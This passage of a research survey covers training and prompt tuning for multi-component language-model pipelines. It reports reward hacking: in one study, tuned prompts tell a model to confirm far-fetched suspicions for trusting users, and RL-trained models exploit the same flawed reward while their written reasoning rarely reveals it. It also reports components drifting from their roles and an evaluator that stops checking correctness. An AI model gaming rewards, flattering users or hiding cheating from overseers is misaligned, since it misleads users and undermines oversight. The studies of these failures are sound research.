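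*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared trained pipelines with trained single models, using larger models. In the mathematics pipeline, a solver proposes a solution and a verifier accepts it or asks for another attempt. With a separate 4-billion-parameter model in each role, average accuracy was 61.1%, against 55.9% for a single model. In the pipeline for questions that need a search engine, a verifier decides whether to call a search component or an answer component. With separate 7-billion-parameter models, this pipeline scored 43.8%, against 42.1% for a single model. These figures come from the paper's improved training method. Under the standard method, the same search pipeline scored 28.0%, far below the single model.

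They also trained a search pipeline with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the verifier and 3-billion-parameter Llama models as the other two components. It matched the pipeline with three 7-billion-parameter models at an estimated 41.8% lower running cost. Qwen and Llama can be trained together on a final reward even though they split text into different tokens.

### When joint training makes a pipeline worse

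Feng and colleagues traced the collapse of their search pipeline to how the standard method scales rewards. The version of GRPO they tested scales each run's reward using the average and standard deviation of rewards across all runs on the same task, then assigns the result to every call in that run. But some components take part in only some runs, and those runs may have a very different success rate from the rest.

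For example, suppose the pipeline runs ten times on one question and succeeds nine times. The average reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so each success gets a multiplier of (1 − 0.9)/0.3 = 0.33 and the failure gets −3. If the verifier called the search component in only two of the runs, one success and the failure, the search component's two updates have multipliers of 0.33 and −3, with a mean square of 4.56. If the trainer instead uses the average and standard deviation of only those two runs, both 0.5, the multipliers are 1 and −1, with a mean square of 1.

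In general, if a component's own runs have average μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, and the whole group has μ and σ, the mean square of its multipliers is

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

Apart from a correction that Feng and colleagues found to be usually small, the average squared size of the component's gradient grows in proportion to this. A component whose runs differ sharply from the group therefore gets occasional very large updates. Their remedy is to compute the average and standard deviation separately for each component, which makes the factor exactly 1. (The method of Ziems and colleagues, which compares each call only with similar calls, is close to this.)

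The sudden spikes in gradient size largely disappeared, and accuracy rose. The effect was largest in the search pipeline with separate 7-billion-parameter models, which had learned under standard GRPO to stop calling the search component. The remedy raised its accuracy from 28.0% to 43.8%. Using each component's own average but the group's standard deviation gave 39.1%, while using the group's average but each component's own standard deviation gave 42.9%, so the mismatch in standard deviations hurt accuracy more than the mismatch in averages.

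The remedy added 1.1 to 2.4 points in the other three search comparisons and 2.2 to 4.5 points in mathematics. Feng and colleagues report an overall relative gain of 15.2% on search, which equals 5.3 points. About three quarters of that gain comes from the one collapsed run.

Wu and colleagues studied a different failure, which appeared when they trained the Engineer and the Solver in long alternating phases. Success on ALFWorld rose from 83.0% to 90.5% after the first stage, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%.

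To find the cause of the drop to 48.5%, they tested the Solver from before and after the drop, with and without the same saved harness. The earlier Solver succeeded on 82.5% of tasks without the harness and 78.5% with it. The later Solver succeeded on 48.0% without it and 31.0% with it. So the Solver had become much worse by itself, and the harness also reduced its success rate more than before.

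In one task, the Solver had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. Because of a bug, the harness missed the record that the cleaning was complete and kept telling the Solver to find and clean the sponge. The earlier Solver finished in 14 turns anyway. The later Solver went in circles until it reached the 50-turn limit, though without the harness it also finished in 14. Wu and colleagues suspect that training with bad guidance damaged the Solver further, but they did not test this directly.

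Training both components at the same time avoided the collapse, but that alone was not enough to produce a gain. Plain joint training reached 88.5%, 2 points below the run with a frozen Engineer. The 97.0% result required four additions:

- the critics, which predict each component's reward, receive information about the conditions the two components are working under;
- each component has its own scale for rewards, much as in *Dr. MAS*;
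- an episode counts for more or less depending on how well it matches the other component's current behaviour;
- the Solver gets an extra round of training after every two joint rounds.

Each addition alone brought success to between 91.5% and 92.5%.

Lu and colleagues report that larger networks can fail when all the components start untrained. On Navigate, accuracy fell from 45.5% with three components to 41.0% with five and 40.5% with seven. When they instead trained three components first, then added two and trained again, accuracy rose to 48.0%. It reached 51.0% after they added two more and trained once more.

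To test why growing the network helps, they also moved the trained adapters to the wrong positions when growing it from three components to five. The two rearranged networks still reached 46% and 47.5%, compared with 48% for the normal arrangement and 41% for one trained from scratch. Most of the benefit therefore came from starting with trained adapters, and keeping them in their original positions added little.

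This evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Navigate questions have only two answers, yes and no, so guessing would score about 50%. The network of seven trained from scratch scored the same as the untrained model, and the one grown in stages scored about the same as guessing. On ARC-Challenge, the larger networks did not beat the network of three with either of the study's two small base models.

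### How far the results reach

In the experiments by Chen, Wang and Wu and their colleagues, training the components on both sides of a text boundary gave better scores than training only one side, which contradicts the idea that a non-differentiable interface prevents joint optimization. The clearest cases are the caption writer paired with the image generator and the Engineer paired with the Solver. The components in each pair have separate weights, so the improvement cannot come from one shared model getting better at several jobs.

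The three trained components in Chen and colleagues' retrieval pipeline were the same model, so practice at one job may have improved the others. The pipeline is therefore less informative about components that belong to different teams and share only the text they exchange. The *NeuroMAS* and *Dr. MAS* experiments include separately trained weights, but their main comparisons are with a single model or with another way of training the whole pipeline, so they do not measure how much would be lost by freezing one component.

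The language models trained in these experiments had at most 9 billion parameters. Larger models could make joint training easier or leave less for it to improve. No pipeline had more than seven components, far fewer than Kimi's Agent Swarm can use, and Feng and colleagues list credit assignment across components and turns among the problems they did not solve.

The tools mostly stayed fixed as well. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues trained the retriever, so the language models adapted to a fixed search engine. In every experiment, the researchers had access to the weights of each component they trained. Developers often lack that access when a pipeline includes another company's model.

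## Can components be tuned together without access to their weights?

A developer who can use a model only through an API can change its instructions, the examples in its prompt and a few settings, but not its weights. If the API also doesn't return token probabilities, the developer can't use the score-function estimator either. The developer can still run the whole pipeline, score the result and search for changes that raise the score.

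### Searching for better prompts

DSPy, a software framework that Khattab and colleagues released in 2023, automates this search for pipelines. The developer supplies the pipeline, some tasks and a way to score the final output. An optimizer then repeats four steps:

1. Propose new instructions for some of the components, or new examples to put in their prompts.
2. Run the pipeline with the new prompts on a batch of tasks.
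3. Score the final outputs.
4. Keep the version with the best average.

The examples can come from the pipeline's own successful runs. If a query led to a correct answer, the optimizer can add the question and query to the query writer's prompt, without anyone judging the query itself. *Aviary* filters its training data in much the same way, but it uses the successful runs to update the weights.

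With ten candidate prompts per component, a pipeline of three components has 1,000 possible combinations and a pipeline of ten has ten billion. Bayesian optimization tests only a few of them. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, predicts the score of each untried combination and the uncertainty of that prediction, and then tests one that looks promising or informative. MIPROv2, one of DSPy's optimizers, chooses instructions and examples this way. A-BAD-BO, a method Chen, Foo and Low introduced in 2024, applies Bayesian optimization to systems that mix black-box and differentiable components. According to *Optimas*, it breaks the system's overall loss into local losses for training the components' weights.

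*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tunes a pipeline's prompts by having a language model read the text the pipeline produces as it runs, which a search based only on scores does not use. In each round, GEPA takes an existing set of prompts and picks the next component in turn. It runs the pipeline on a few tasks and gives the language model that component's prompt, inputs and outputs, along with the final scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. The language model then rewrites the component's prompt. If the pipeline now scores better on the same tasks, GEPA adds the new set of prompts to its pool and tests it on a larger validation set.

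GEPA sometimes continues from a set that isn't the best in the pool. Suppose set A gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right, set B gets 1 and 2, and set C gets only 4. GEPA drops B because A does at least as well on every question, but keeps C because no other set gets question 4 right. It then continues from A with probability 3/4 and from C with probability 1/4. This rule averaged 61.3 on four benchmarks, compared with 54.9 for always continuing from the best set.

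One of the tuned prompts belonged to a query writer like the one in the Sydney Opera House pipeline, except that it writes the query for the second of two searches. Its original prompt was a single line naming the input and output fields. The tuned prompt includes the fact that the first search uses the original question, an observation that the first documents often cover only one of the entities involved, and advice to search for whatever is missing. In one of its examples, the summary of the first search gives the population of a small parish, but the question concerns the wider region, so the query should be "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". The tuning process scored only the final answers, yet it produced instructions about what the neighbouring components do and need.

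Prompt search can also make a pipeline worse. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) extended GEPA to teams of language-model components and improved the average score on seven of nine tasks, but individual results ranged from a gain of 24 percentage points to a loss of 16. The method worked better when the components exchanged messages in a fixed format, and had more trouble as teams grew. The initial prompt also matters. When Liu, Xia and colleagues, in *Reflection in the Dark*, started GEPA with a defective prompt for school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%.

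Another problem is that the optimizer can pick a prompt that scored well by luck. Suppose twenty prompts each have a true accuracy of 60%, and the optimizer tests each on a different set of 50 questions. The top-scoring prompt will get about 73% on average, and the optimizer will keep it although it is no better than the others.

### Criticism passed back through the pipeline

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, went further in imitating backpropagation. (*Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*.) Suppose the Sydney Opera House pipeline searches for the building's history and gives the wrong year. TextGrad would proceed roughly as follows:

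1. A language model criticizes the final answer.
2. Another call shows a model the reader's input, its answer and the criticism, and asks how the input should change. The reply might be that the documents need to cover the architect.
3. The next calls pass this back through the search engine to the query, and then to the query writer's instructions.
4. A last call rewrites the instructions to take account of the criticism.

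The method needs at most one extra call per round for each connection in the pipeline. In one test, it rewrote the prompt for a counting task and raised accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9%.

The feedback takes the same kind of route as in backpropagation. It travels backwards through the same graph, a component whose output goes to several others collects criticism from all of them, and the procedure is the same for any pipeline. But the content of the feedback is different. In the two-weight network, the derivative, 6, was exact, and any small enough step against it was certain to lower the loss. A written criticism has no magnitude, and it is a model's guess, made without testing whether a different query would have led to a better answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradient a metaphor.

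Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether textual feedback works like a gradient. They tuned a single model's prompt on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with made-up operations. Replacing the correct answers in the training data with wrong ones did not significantly lower test accuracy on any of the three, whereas with real gradients it should have ruined the training. Ten passes over the same 30 questions produced no overfitting, and training on consistently wrong answers did not teach the model to give them. Melcer and colleagues think the feedback mostly produces general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep within the length limit, which doesn't depend on the answer to any particular question.

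Some of the tests used only five runs per condition and would have missed all but very large effects, and none tested a pipeline. Still, the finding means that a higher score after textual feedback does not show that the final result shaped the component. The model might have written equally good advice without seeing that result. GEPA is less open to this doubt because it keeps a new prompt only if the measured score improves.

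One of the best prompts in the study gained accuracy from a false claim about the task. In the logic puzzles, "unknown" is occasionally the right answer, but the model gives it too often. During training, a critic wrongly marked down an answer of "unknown", and the rewritten prompt then included the claim that these puzzles always have definite answers. Accuracy went up because "unknown" is usually wrong.

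Long pipelines add a problem of blame. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TextResNet*, describe three ways that criticism goes wrong in a chain, all of which could happen in the running example:

- The query writer searched for the wrong thing, but by the time the criticism reaches it, it says only that the answer should be more accurate.
- The documents don't contain the year, and the reader receives an instruction to give one anyway, so it learns to make one up.
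- The documents contain the right year and the reader misreads it, but the criticism travels on to the query writer and changes a query that was fine.

On a five-component pipeline for HotpotQA, TextGrad scored 24.9 on F1, below the 33.9 of the untuned pipeline. TextResNet reached 46.2 with four changes, which Huang and colleagues added one at a time. Making each component add to the earlier text instead of rewriting it gained 7.3 points. Having a language model split every criticism into a local part and an upstream part gained 4.5, sending each part only where it belongs gained 1.0, and focusing more effort on the components that receive the most local criticism gained 8.5. The third change contributed little by itself, but the fourth depends on it. DSPy, which passes no criticism back, scored 44.9 on the same pipeline.

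TextGrad's poor score is weaker evidence than it seems. *Optimas* and a third paper give exactly the same figure for this task, 24.86 with a spread of 1.19, so all three papers evidently report the same experiment. Agrawal and colleagues used a different model and pipeline and found that TextGrad raised the HotpotQA score from 38.0 to 62.3.

The third paper, *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect of pipeline length directly. It extended a programming pipeline from 4 components to 20 by adding stages that only tidied the code, and TextGrad's feedback grew from 2,000 tokens to more than 32,000. Summarizing the feedback kept it short, but the share of components that improved after receiving it fell from 36% to 5%, because specific corrections, such as one for a missing variable, had turned into advice to improve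 code quality.

Their own method avoids the chain. Each component first improves its prompt using its own critic, then makes small edits guided by the final result. This scored 48.7 on HotpotQA. With the first stage alone, the score was 22.3, well below the untuned pipeline's, so the coordination between components came from the second stage.

### A local reward for each component

*Optimas* replaces written criticism with a number. It gives each component its own local reward, a learned function that scores the component's output and that should agree with the final result. Let r be the local reward, x the component's input, and y⁺ and y⁻ two possible outputs. The alignment condition is:

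if r(x, y⁺) ≥ r(x, y⁻), then E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻]

Here R is the final reward and E averages over the downstream components' behavior. In the running example, the query ending in "architect" leads to a right answer more often than the one ending in "history", so the local reward has to be higher for "architect", by any margin.

To train r, the system runs up to the component, samples two outputs from it, and completes the run several times from each. The output with the higher average final reward becomes y⁺, and the other becomes y⁻. Training then minimizes −log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), the same kind of loss DPO uses. Once r is accurate enough, an optimizer can compare hundreds of queries without running the search engine or the reader.

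The condition holds only for the current pipeline. If the reader is retuned to do better with history pages, the ranking of the two queries may flip. *Optimas* therefore collects a small batch of new comparisons after every change and updates the local rewards. It accepts a change only if the final score improves on a validation set.

| Pipeline | Untuned | TextGrad | DSPy | *Optimas* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
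| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical retrieval | 40.7 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA | 33.8 | 24.9 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Programming | 36.7 | 35.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 |

The three methods used similar numbers of full runs, about 700 to 800 on average. *Optimas* reports an average relative gain of 11.9% over the best alternative. On two of the five tasks, however, this figure leaves out a stronger baseline from the same table, and including it lowers the average to about 10.6%.

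The table is not a clean test of local rewards against other ways of tuning prompts, because *Optimas* can also choose which model does each job, adjust numerical settings, and train weights where it has access to them. On the medical questions, a method that only chooses models reached 67.9, so most of the gain there could come from better models.

A separate test compared pairs of outputs from a single component. The local rewards favored the output with the higher expected final reward 78% of the time. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, chose it 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. TextGrad's critics have more information because they are given the run's outcome. Still, the result suggests that reading a component's output is an unreliable way to judge it, since an output that looks good may not suit the components that come next.

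The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the procedure reaches a point where changing any single component can't improve the result, though changing two at once still might. In the game that Peshkin and colleagues describe, the pair that ends up with a reward of 5 is at such a point.

### Prompt tuning against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO on pipelines built around the open model Qwen3-8B. GRPO updated the model's weights and had 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA changed only the prompts and used about 3,900 runs on average.

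| Benchmark | Untuned | GRPO | GEPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking facts against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
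| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA used most of its runs to check candidates against the validation set. Counting only training runs, it needed between 6 and 179 to match GRPO's best validation score on four of the tasks. A transcript can show details that a pass or fail result can't, such as that a system's second search repeated its first, and a language model can already suggest a fix for that.

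The comparison favors GEPA more than it appears to, for two reasons. First, at least one of the starting prompts was a single line, so some of the gain may come from instructions that any engineer would have written. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) instead started GEPA from a carefully hand-written prompt for a component that reviews another's tool calls. The prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens, but accuracy rose by only 1.5 points on one measure and 2.8 on the other. Second, the budget of 24,000 runs is a tiny fraction of what went into training DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

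The order changes with longer training. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), which also has Agrawal as a lead author, concludes that prompt tuning alone typically can't match the gains from updating weights. Its method alternates a round of GEPA with several weight updates that use the new prompts. The estimated accuracy at which each method would level off was 47.4% for the combination and 43.0% for reinforcement learning alone on predicting a program's output, 49.2% and 46.4% on mathematics, and 25.0% and 17.3% on a hard version of HoVer. At the same reward, the combination had also moved the model up to 70% less from its original behaviour. The prompts evidently took on some of the adaptation that would otherwise have gone into the weights.

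These experiments trained single models, but nothing in the method prevents using it on a pipeline where some components have open weights and others are available only through an API. It can also tune text other than prompts. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) applies GEPA's loop to tool descriptions, stored skills and examples.

### Can people still read the result?

When a component learns through changes to its prompt, a person can read what it has learned. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll tested how useful this is by comparing GEPA with reinforcement learning on three tasks they built with deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, simulated users described a far-fetched suspicion, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice in the past. GEPA's prompt contained explicit instructions to sort users into skeptics and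 believers, then debunk the suspicion for skeptics and confirm it for believers. Models trained with reinforcement learning also learned to exploit the flaw, but their written reasoning very rarely mentioned treating the two groups differently.

Across the three tasks, most of the prompts that caused frequent cheating openly described the cheating. Deleting those passages reduced it and generally kept the legitimate improvements, though sometimes a leftover phrase still encouraged it indirectly. A prompt also may not mention a trick that the model already used before tuning. In two of the three tasks, no prompt led to as much reward as reinforcement learning, so some of what the model learned through reinforcement learning may be hard to put into words.

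Tuning can make prompts longer, and long prompts are harder to check. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA tuned the prompt of an agent that works in a computer terminal. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and 195 after a second. Much of the added text was lessons named after individual training tasks, and the prompt tuned on the first set made the agent worse on the second. But the researchers could find the cause by reading the prompt, which they could not have done with a change to the weights.

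### How much pressure reaches a component with fixed weights?

On HotpotQA, the score rose by 20 points while the weights stayed fixed. The search kept instructions based on the final result, and those instructions changed what the query writer sent to neighbouring components. This is training pressure under this report's definition, and it is joint optimization when the search tunes several prompts for one final score. The pressure does not change the model itself, so the API's other customers still get the same model.

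How much prompt tuning can achieve depends on what the model will do when asked. A prompt can draw out behavior the model already has, like searching for the missing entity, but it is a poor way to teach a new skill. That may be why GRPO kept its lead on competition mathematics. A component with no prompt, like an ordinary search engine, can be tuned only through its settings, such as the number of documents it returns.

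Adapting components through prompts also makes them easier to replace. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts tuned for Qwen3-8B and used them unchanged in pipelines built on GPT-4.1 mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 when GEPA tuned the prompts for GPT-4.1 mini directly. About three quarters of the gain therefore did not depend on tuning for the model that used the prompts. The remaining quarter could reflect a fit to one particular model, but Qwen3-8B is also the weaker of the two, so GEPA may simply have found worse prompts with it. Replacing a neighbouring component is riskier because the query writer's prompt describes what the first search does. If someone changes that search, the description may become false, but an engineer can find and correct it.

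## Do components keep their assigned jobs under joint training?

A pipeline's final accuracy can rise because every component got better at its own job or because one took over another's, and the score alone doesn't show which. To distinguish these cases, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained two pipelines on the final answer alone in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*. In both, accuracy rose while one component moved away from its assigned job, a change they call role drift.

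Cao and colleagues trained both pipelines with REINFORCE, using the average reward from several runs on the same question as the baseline. Each trained component had its own small adapter. They repeated the training with three random seeds, for ten epochs (passes through the training questions) each time.

### A decomposer that did the solver's work

One pipeline answers questions from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question requires several linked facts. A decomposer, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, reads the question and supporting passages and writes two to four simpler sub-questions. A solver with only 0.5 billion parameters then answers them in order. The decomposer's prompt instructs it to leave out the answers and write "#1" wherever a sub-question needs the answer to sub-question 1. In the prompt's example, the first sub-question is which country contains Mount Everest,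 and the second should use "the population of #1", not "the population of Nepal".

To detect drift, Cao and colleagues measured the share of sub-questions that contained an answer. For example, one question was which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer's first sub-question was where Imperial, Texas, is, but its second was which other county borders Pecos County. The decomposer had already found Pecos County in the passages, which was the solver's first step. The solver still had to find the final answer, Crockett County, so the decomposer can leak an answer and still leave the solver part of its work.

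The share of sub-questions containing an answer rose from 0.14 to 0.60 during training, while accuracy rose from about 0.24 to 0.55. Most of the increase in the share came after the fourth epoch, when it tripled within a single epoch. The share rose in all three runs, by a factor of two to five.

The score-function estimator partly explains the jump. In the earlier example with two messages, the gradient was p(1 − p) times the difference in success between them. A step of that size changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p), so p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². If leaking always raises the success rate by the same amount, it spreads about four times as fast when half the sub-questions leak as when 14% do.

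### A reader that paid less attention to the documents

The other pipeline answers yes/no questions from HotpotQA. A query writer and a reader, each with 3 billion parameters, work with a frozen word-matching search engine. The reader is told to answer from the retrieved passages and to say so if they don't support an answer. Unlike the decomposer, this pipeline learned from examples for three epochs before reinforcement learning.

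This test changed the evidence. For the question "Are Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo in the same state?", the original passages place both in California. The altered ones place Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that follows them should switch from yes to no. Before reinforcement learning, the reader gave the answer that the altered passages supported 86% of the time. Cao and colleagues write that this fell to 54%, close to the 50.6% they give for a reader that ignores the passages, but their results table gives 58.9% at epoch 9. The table's figure is better to use because it is explicitly an average over the three seeds and has a matching figure for the runs with a penalty against drift.

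A reader can score near 50% while still using the passages. The altered passages always imply the opposite of the true answer, so a reader that relied on a perfect memory would score zero, and one that guessed would score about half. A score of 58.9% could come from following the passages on 59% of questions and giving the true answer from memory on the rest, or from following them on 18% and guessing on the rest.

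Cao and colleagues also gave the reader unrelated passages, and it still answered 18.7% of the questions correctly. They take this as evidence that it had learned to answer from memory regardless of the passage. But random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the reader must have declined to answer most of them.

With the same instructions, the original Qwen model followed altered evidence 65.9% of the time and answered correctly with unrelated passages 20.5% of the time. The examples had made the reader much more faithful to the passages, and reinforcement learning largely undid this. The reader ended up slightly less responsive to altered evidence than the original model, but no better at answering without useful passages.

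This change is unsurprising given the reward. When the search engine returns the wrong passage, a reader that answers that the evidence is insufficient gets no reward, while one that guesses yes or no is right about half the time. Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), citing work by Goyal and colleagues, explains that training on many answers a model can already give from memory makes it rely more on memory and tend to ignore the retrieved text.

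### Why the drift was hard to notice

Suppose one run reaches "Crockett County" through abstract sub-questions and another reaches it through a leaked name. Both earn a reward of 1, even though only the first kept to the assigned jobs. If leaking makes the right answer more likely, training reinforces leaking. Checking the final answer more carefully would not help, because it is correct in both runs.

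*BOW* (2025) proves a related result about a single model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, and the answer no longer depends on the reasoning, the average gradient for the reasoning is zero, although the answer can keep improving. The same is true of a query writer whose reader ignores the documents.

The messages were readable throughout. "Which other county does Pecos County, Texas share a border with?" is an ordinary English question that means what it appears to mean. Cao and colleagues found the problem by looking for names that should not have been there. Someone checking only that the messages were clear and relevant would probably have missed it.

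Reading the messages would help even less with the reader, which outputs "yes" whether it found the answer in the passage or remembered it. Detecting a switch from one to the other requires altering the passage and running the reader again.

### How much of the improvement depended on drift?

Cao and colleagues then trained the same pipelines with a penalty called Role Anchor. It compares a component's next-token probabilities under two prompts, one that describes its role in full and one that is more neutral. The difference between the log probabilities shows how the full description changes the component's choices, which may include making "#1" more likely and "Pecos" less likely. The penalty grows as this effect moves away from what it was before reinforcement learning, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts against the final reward.

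| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Final reward only | With Role Anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposer pipeline: accuracy | about 0.24 | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Decomposer pipeline: sub-questions containing an answer | 0.14 | 0.596 | 0.143 |
| Retrieval pipeline: accuracy | not given | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Retrieval pipeline: follows altered evidence | 0.86 | 0.589 | 0.869 |

In the decomposer pipeline, training on the final reward alone raised accuracy by 0.310. With the penalty, the gain was 0.057, or 82% smaller. Cao and colleagues report the reduction as 86% ± 19, which is the average of the percentages from the three runs.

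They conclude that most of the improvement came from the decomposer doing the solver's job. The figure shows only how much of the gain disappeared under this penalty, which may also have blocked legitimate learning. When they varied λ, leaking fell almost steadily as the penalty grew stronger. Accuracy fell at intermediate strengths but partly recovered, to 0.35, at the strongest. If accuracy had fallen only because there was less leaking, it should not have recovered while leaking kept falling.

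The analysis of the weights doesn't settle this either. Without the penalty, successive updates to the decomposer pointed in increasingly similar directions around the time of the jump. With it, the updates no longer moved in the direction associated with drift, but they had almost no consistent direction, as one would expect if there was little legitimate learning to do or if the penalty prevented it. A more direct test would be to take the decomposer trained without the penalty, replace the leaked names with placeholders and measure the accuracy again.

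Keeping the reader to its job lowered accuracy much less, by 0.067, or about 12 of the 176 test questions, and the reader went back to following altered evidence. In the comparison of penalty strengths, a mild penalty (λ = 0.02) raised accuracy from 0.34 to 0.41, while evidence-following rose from 0.75 to 0.90. But the pipeline without a penalty scored 0.447 in the main experiment, so the mild penalty beat only the lower baseline from its own comparison, and a gain this small needs to be replicated.

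The decomposer result is harder to dismiss because leaking increased substantially in every run. But Cao and colleagues chose a very weak solver, partly to increase the pressure on the decomposer. A stronger solver could answer more of the abstract sub-questions, so leaking would help less. They also built each test around the failure they expected. Two pipelines with small models and at most 200 test questions each can show that large role drift is possible, but not how common it is.

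### Takeovers in other pipelines

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked this independently in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, using three sizes of Qwen3 model. In one of their pipelines, a generator attempts a mathematics problem and an evaluator gives a verdict and a critique. If the evaluator doesn't accept the answer, the generator tries again, with up to three attempts in total. Both components learn from whether the final answer is correct.

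Zeng and colleagues looked at problems where the first attempt was wrong and the final answer right, and counted how often the evaluator had stated the correct answer before the generator did:

| Model size | Separate adapters | One shared adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 344 of 408 (84%) | 109 of 172 (63%) |
| 1.7 billion | 88 of 293 (30%) | 73 of 123 (59%) |
| 4 billion | 34 of 503 (7%) | 9 of 115 (8%) |

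With the smallest model and separate adapters, the share rose from 25% after 100 training steps to 84% after 230, so the takeover developed during training. The takeover was rare in the largest model. This suggests the decomposer result may not hold for more capable components, although Zeng and colleagues trained each configuration only once and tested no model above 4 billion parameters.

The larger evaluators changed in another way. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter evaluator rejected 67% of complete but wrong answers and about 20% of correct ones. After 90 steps with separate adapters, it rejected only 15% of complete but wrong answers. It had mostly stopped judging whether an answer was right and instead checked whether the generator had finished before reaching the length limit.

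The generator adapted to this by increasingly finishing its first attempt only when the answer was likely to be right. Otherwise it ran into the limit and continued on the next turn. By step 220, 60% of its first attempts were incomplete, up from 4%, but 98% of those it finished were correct. The pipeline's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 75.2%. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the evaluator with one line of code that retries every incomplete attempt, accuracy was 74.9%, so the trained evaluator added almost nothing over this rule.

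Some drift shows up only when a component's output is used outside the pipeline. In one programming run, several workers wrote candidate programs and a synthesizer wrote the final one. The workers stopped adding the mark that closes a code block, so their programs counted as wrong when graded separately. The synthesizer closed its own block, so the workers' omission never lowered the final reward. It could have caused errors for anyone who reused those workers with a different synthesizer.

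When one component takes over another's job, it can also limit the pipeline's performance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, an existing system in which a planner guides a reasoner through mathematics problems. The two share one set of weights. To measure a message's influence, they blocked the model's attention to it and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. During training, the reasoner's influence fell toward zero. The reasoner often left its messages blank or copied the planner, which ended up doing nearly all the reasoning.

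Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after, a difference of about three questions out of 500. The average over seven benchmarks rose slightly, from 50.2% to 52.0%. One component had almost stopped contributing, but again this was hard to tell from the scores.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each run's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both succeed, each turn in the shorter run gets twice the weight. Blank or copied messages tend to shorten a run, so training reinforced them. Removing the division helped but did not fully restore the reasoner's contribution. The full remedy, which also rewards messages for influencing later steps and lets the reasoner discard its earlier work, raised the average to 58.4%. Getting both components to contribute improved accuracy here,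 whereas holding the decomposer to its role reduced it.

### Divisions of labour that training strengthened

Joint training can also make components more specialized. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two components to find paths through a grid. One writes and runs code, and the other checks the result and gives the final list of moves. The components solved 96.0% of the tasks when trained together, but only 16.0% when trained separately and then combined. Swapping the weights of the two jointly trained components, so that each did the other's job, reduced the success rate to 6.0%.

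The swap shows that the two components had learned different things, but not that they had kept to their assigned jobs. A decomposer that leaks answers and a solver that copies them would probably fail a swap too. Better evidence comes from the exchanges between the components, in which the code-writing component produced suitable search algorithms and the other corrected the final moves. An important difference from the decomposer pipeline is that each component was rewarded for its own job as well as for the team's result. In the programming version, for example, the component that writes tests was rewarded when a known correct program passed them.

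Components can also develop useful roles that nobody assigned. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), seven agents with separate adapters played Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone keeps a river clean. Three agents learned to collect apples, gathering about 57 to 60 each. Three others collected none and cleaned the river, and the seventh barely moved. When the agents shared one adapter, they behaved much alike. In a cooking game where every agent could reach everything it needed, they earned high rewards without coordinating. The division of labour seems to have depended on the task requiring it and on the agents having separate weights.

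Researchers disagree about whether specialization needs rewards for individual components. In *LangMARL* (2026), two agents at first solved programming problems in the same way, but over five epochs one specialized in writing code and the other in reviewing it. The method explicitly credits each agent for its contribution, and it performed worse in two games when all the agents received only a shared reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026) instead trains every agent on one collective reward and lets each learn its own role. Because the designer then doesn't decide in advance which component should do what, role drift in the sense used by Cao and colleagues no longer applies.

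Components also overstep their roles without joint training. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (2026) measured overstepping rates of 46.4% with a Qwen model and 43.4% with a Llama model in ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company with language models. Fine-tuning to keep each component to its role description cut these rates to 8.4% and 0.2%. It did so without reducing task success, which rose from 67.7% to 69.1% with Qwen and from 61.7% to 67.6% with Llama. Because overstepping can be this common beforehand, a test for drift needs a measurement from before joint training. Otherwise, researchers may blame the training for a habit the model already had.

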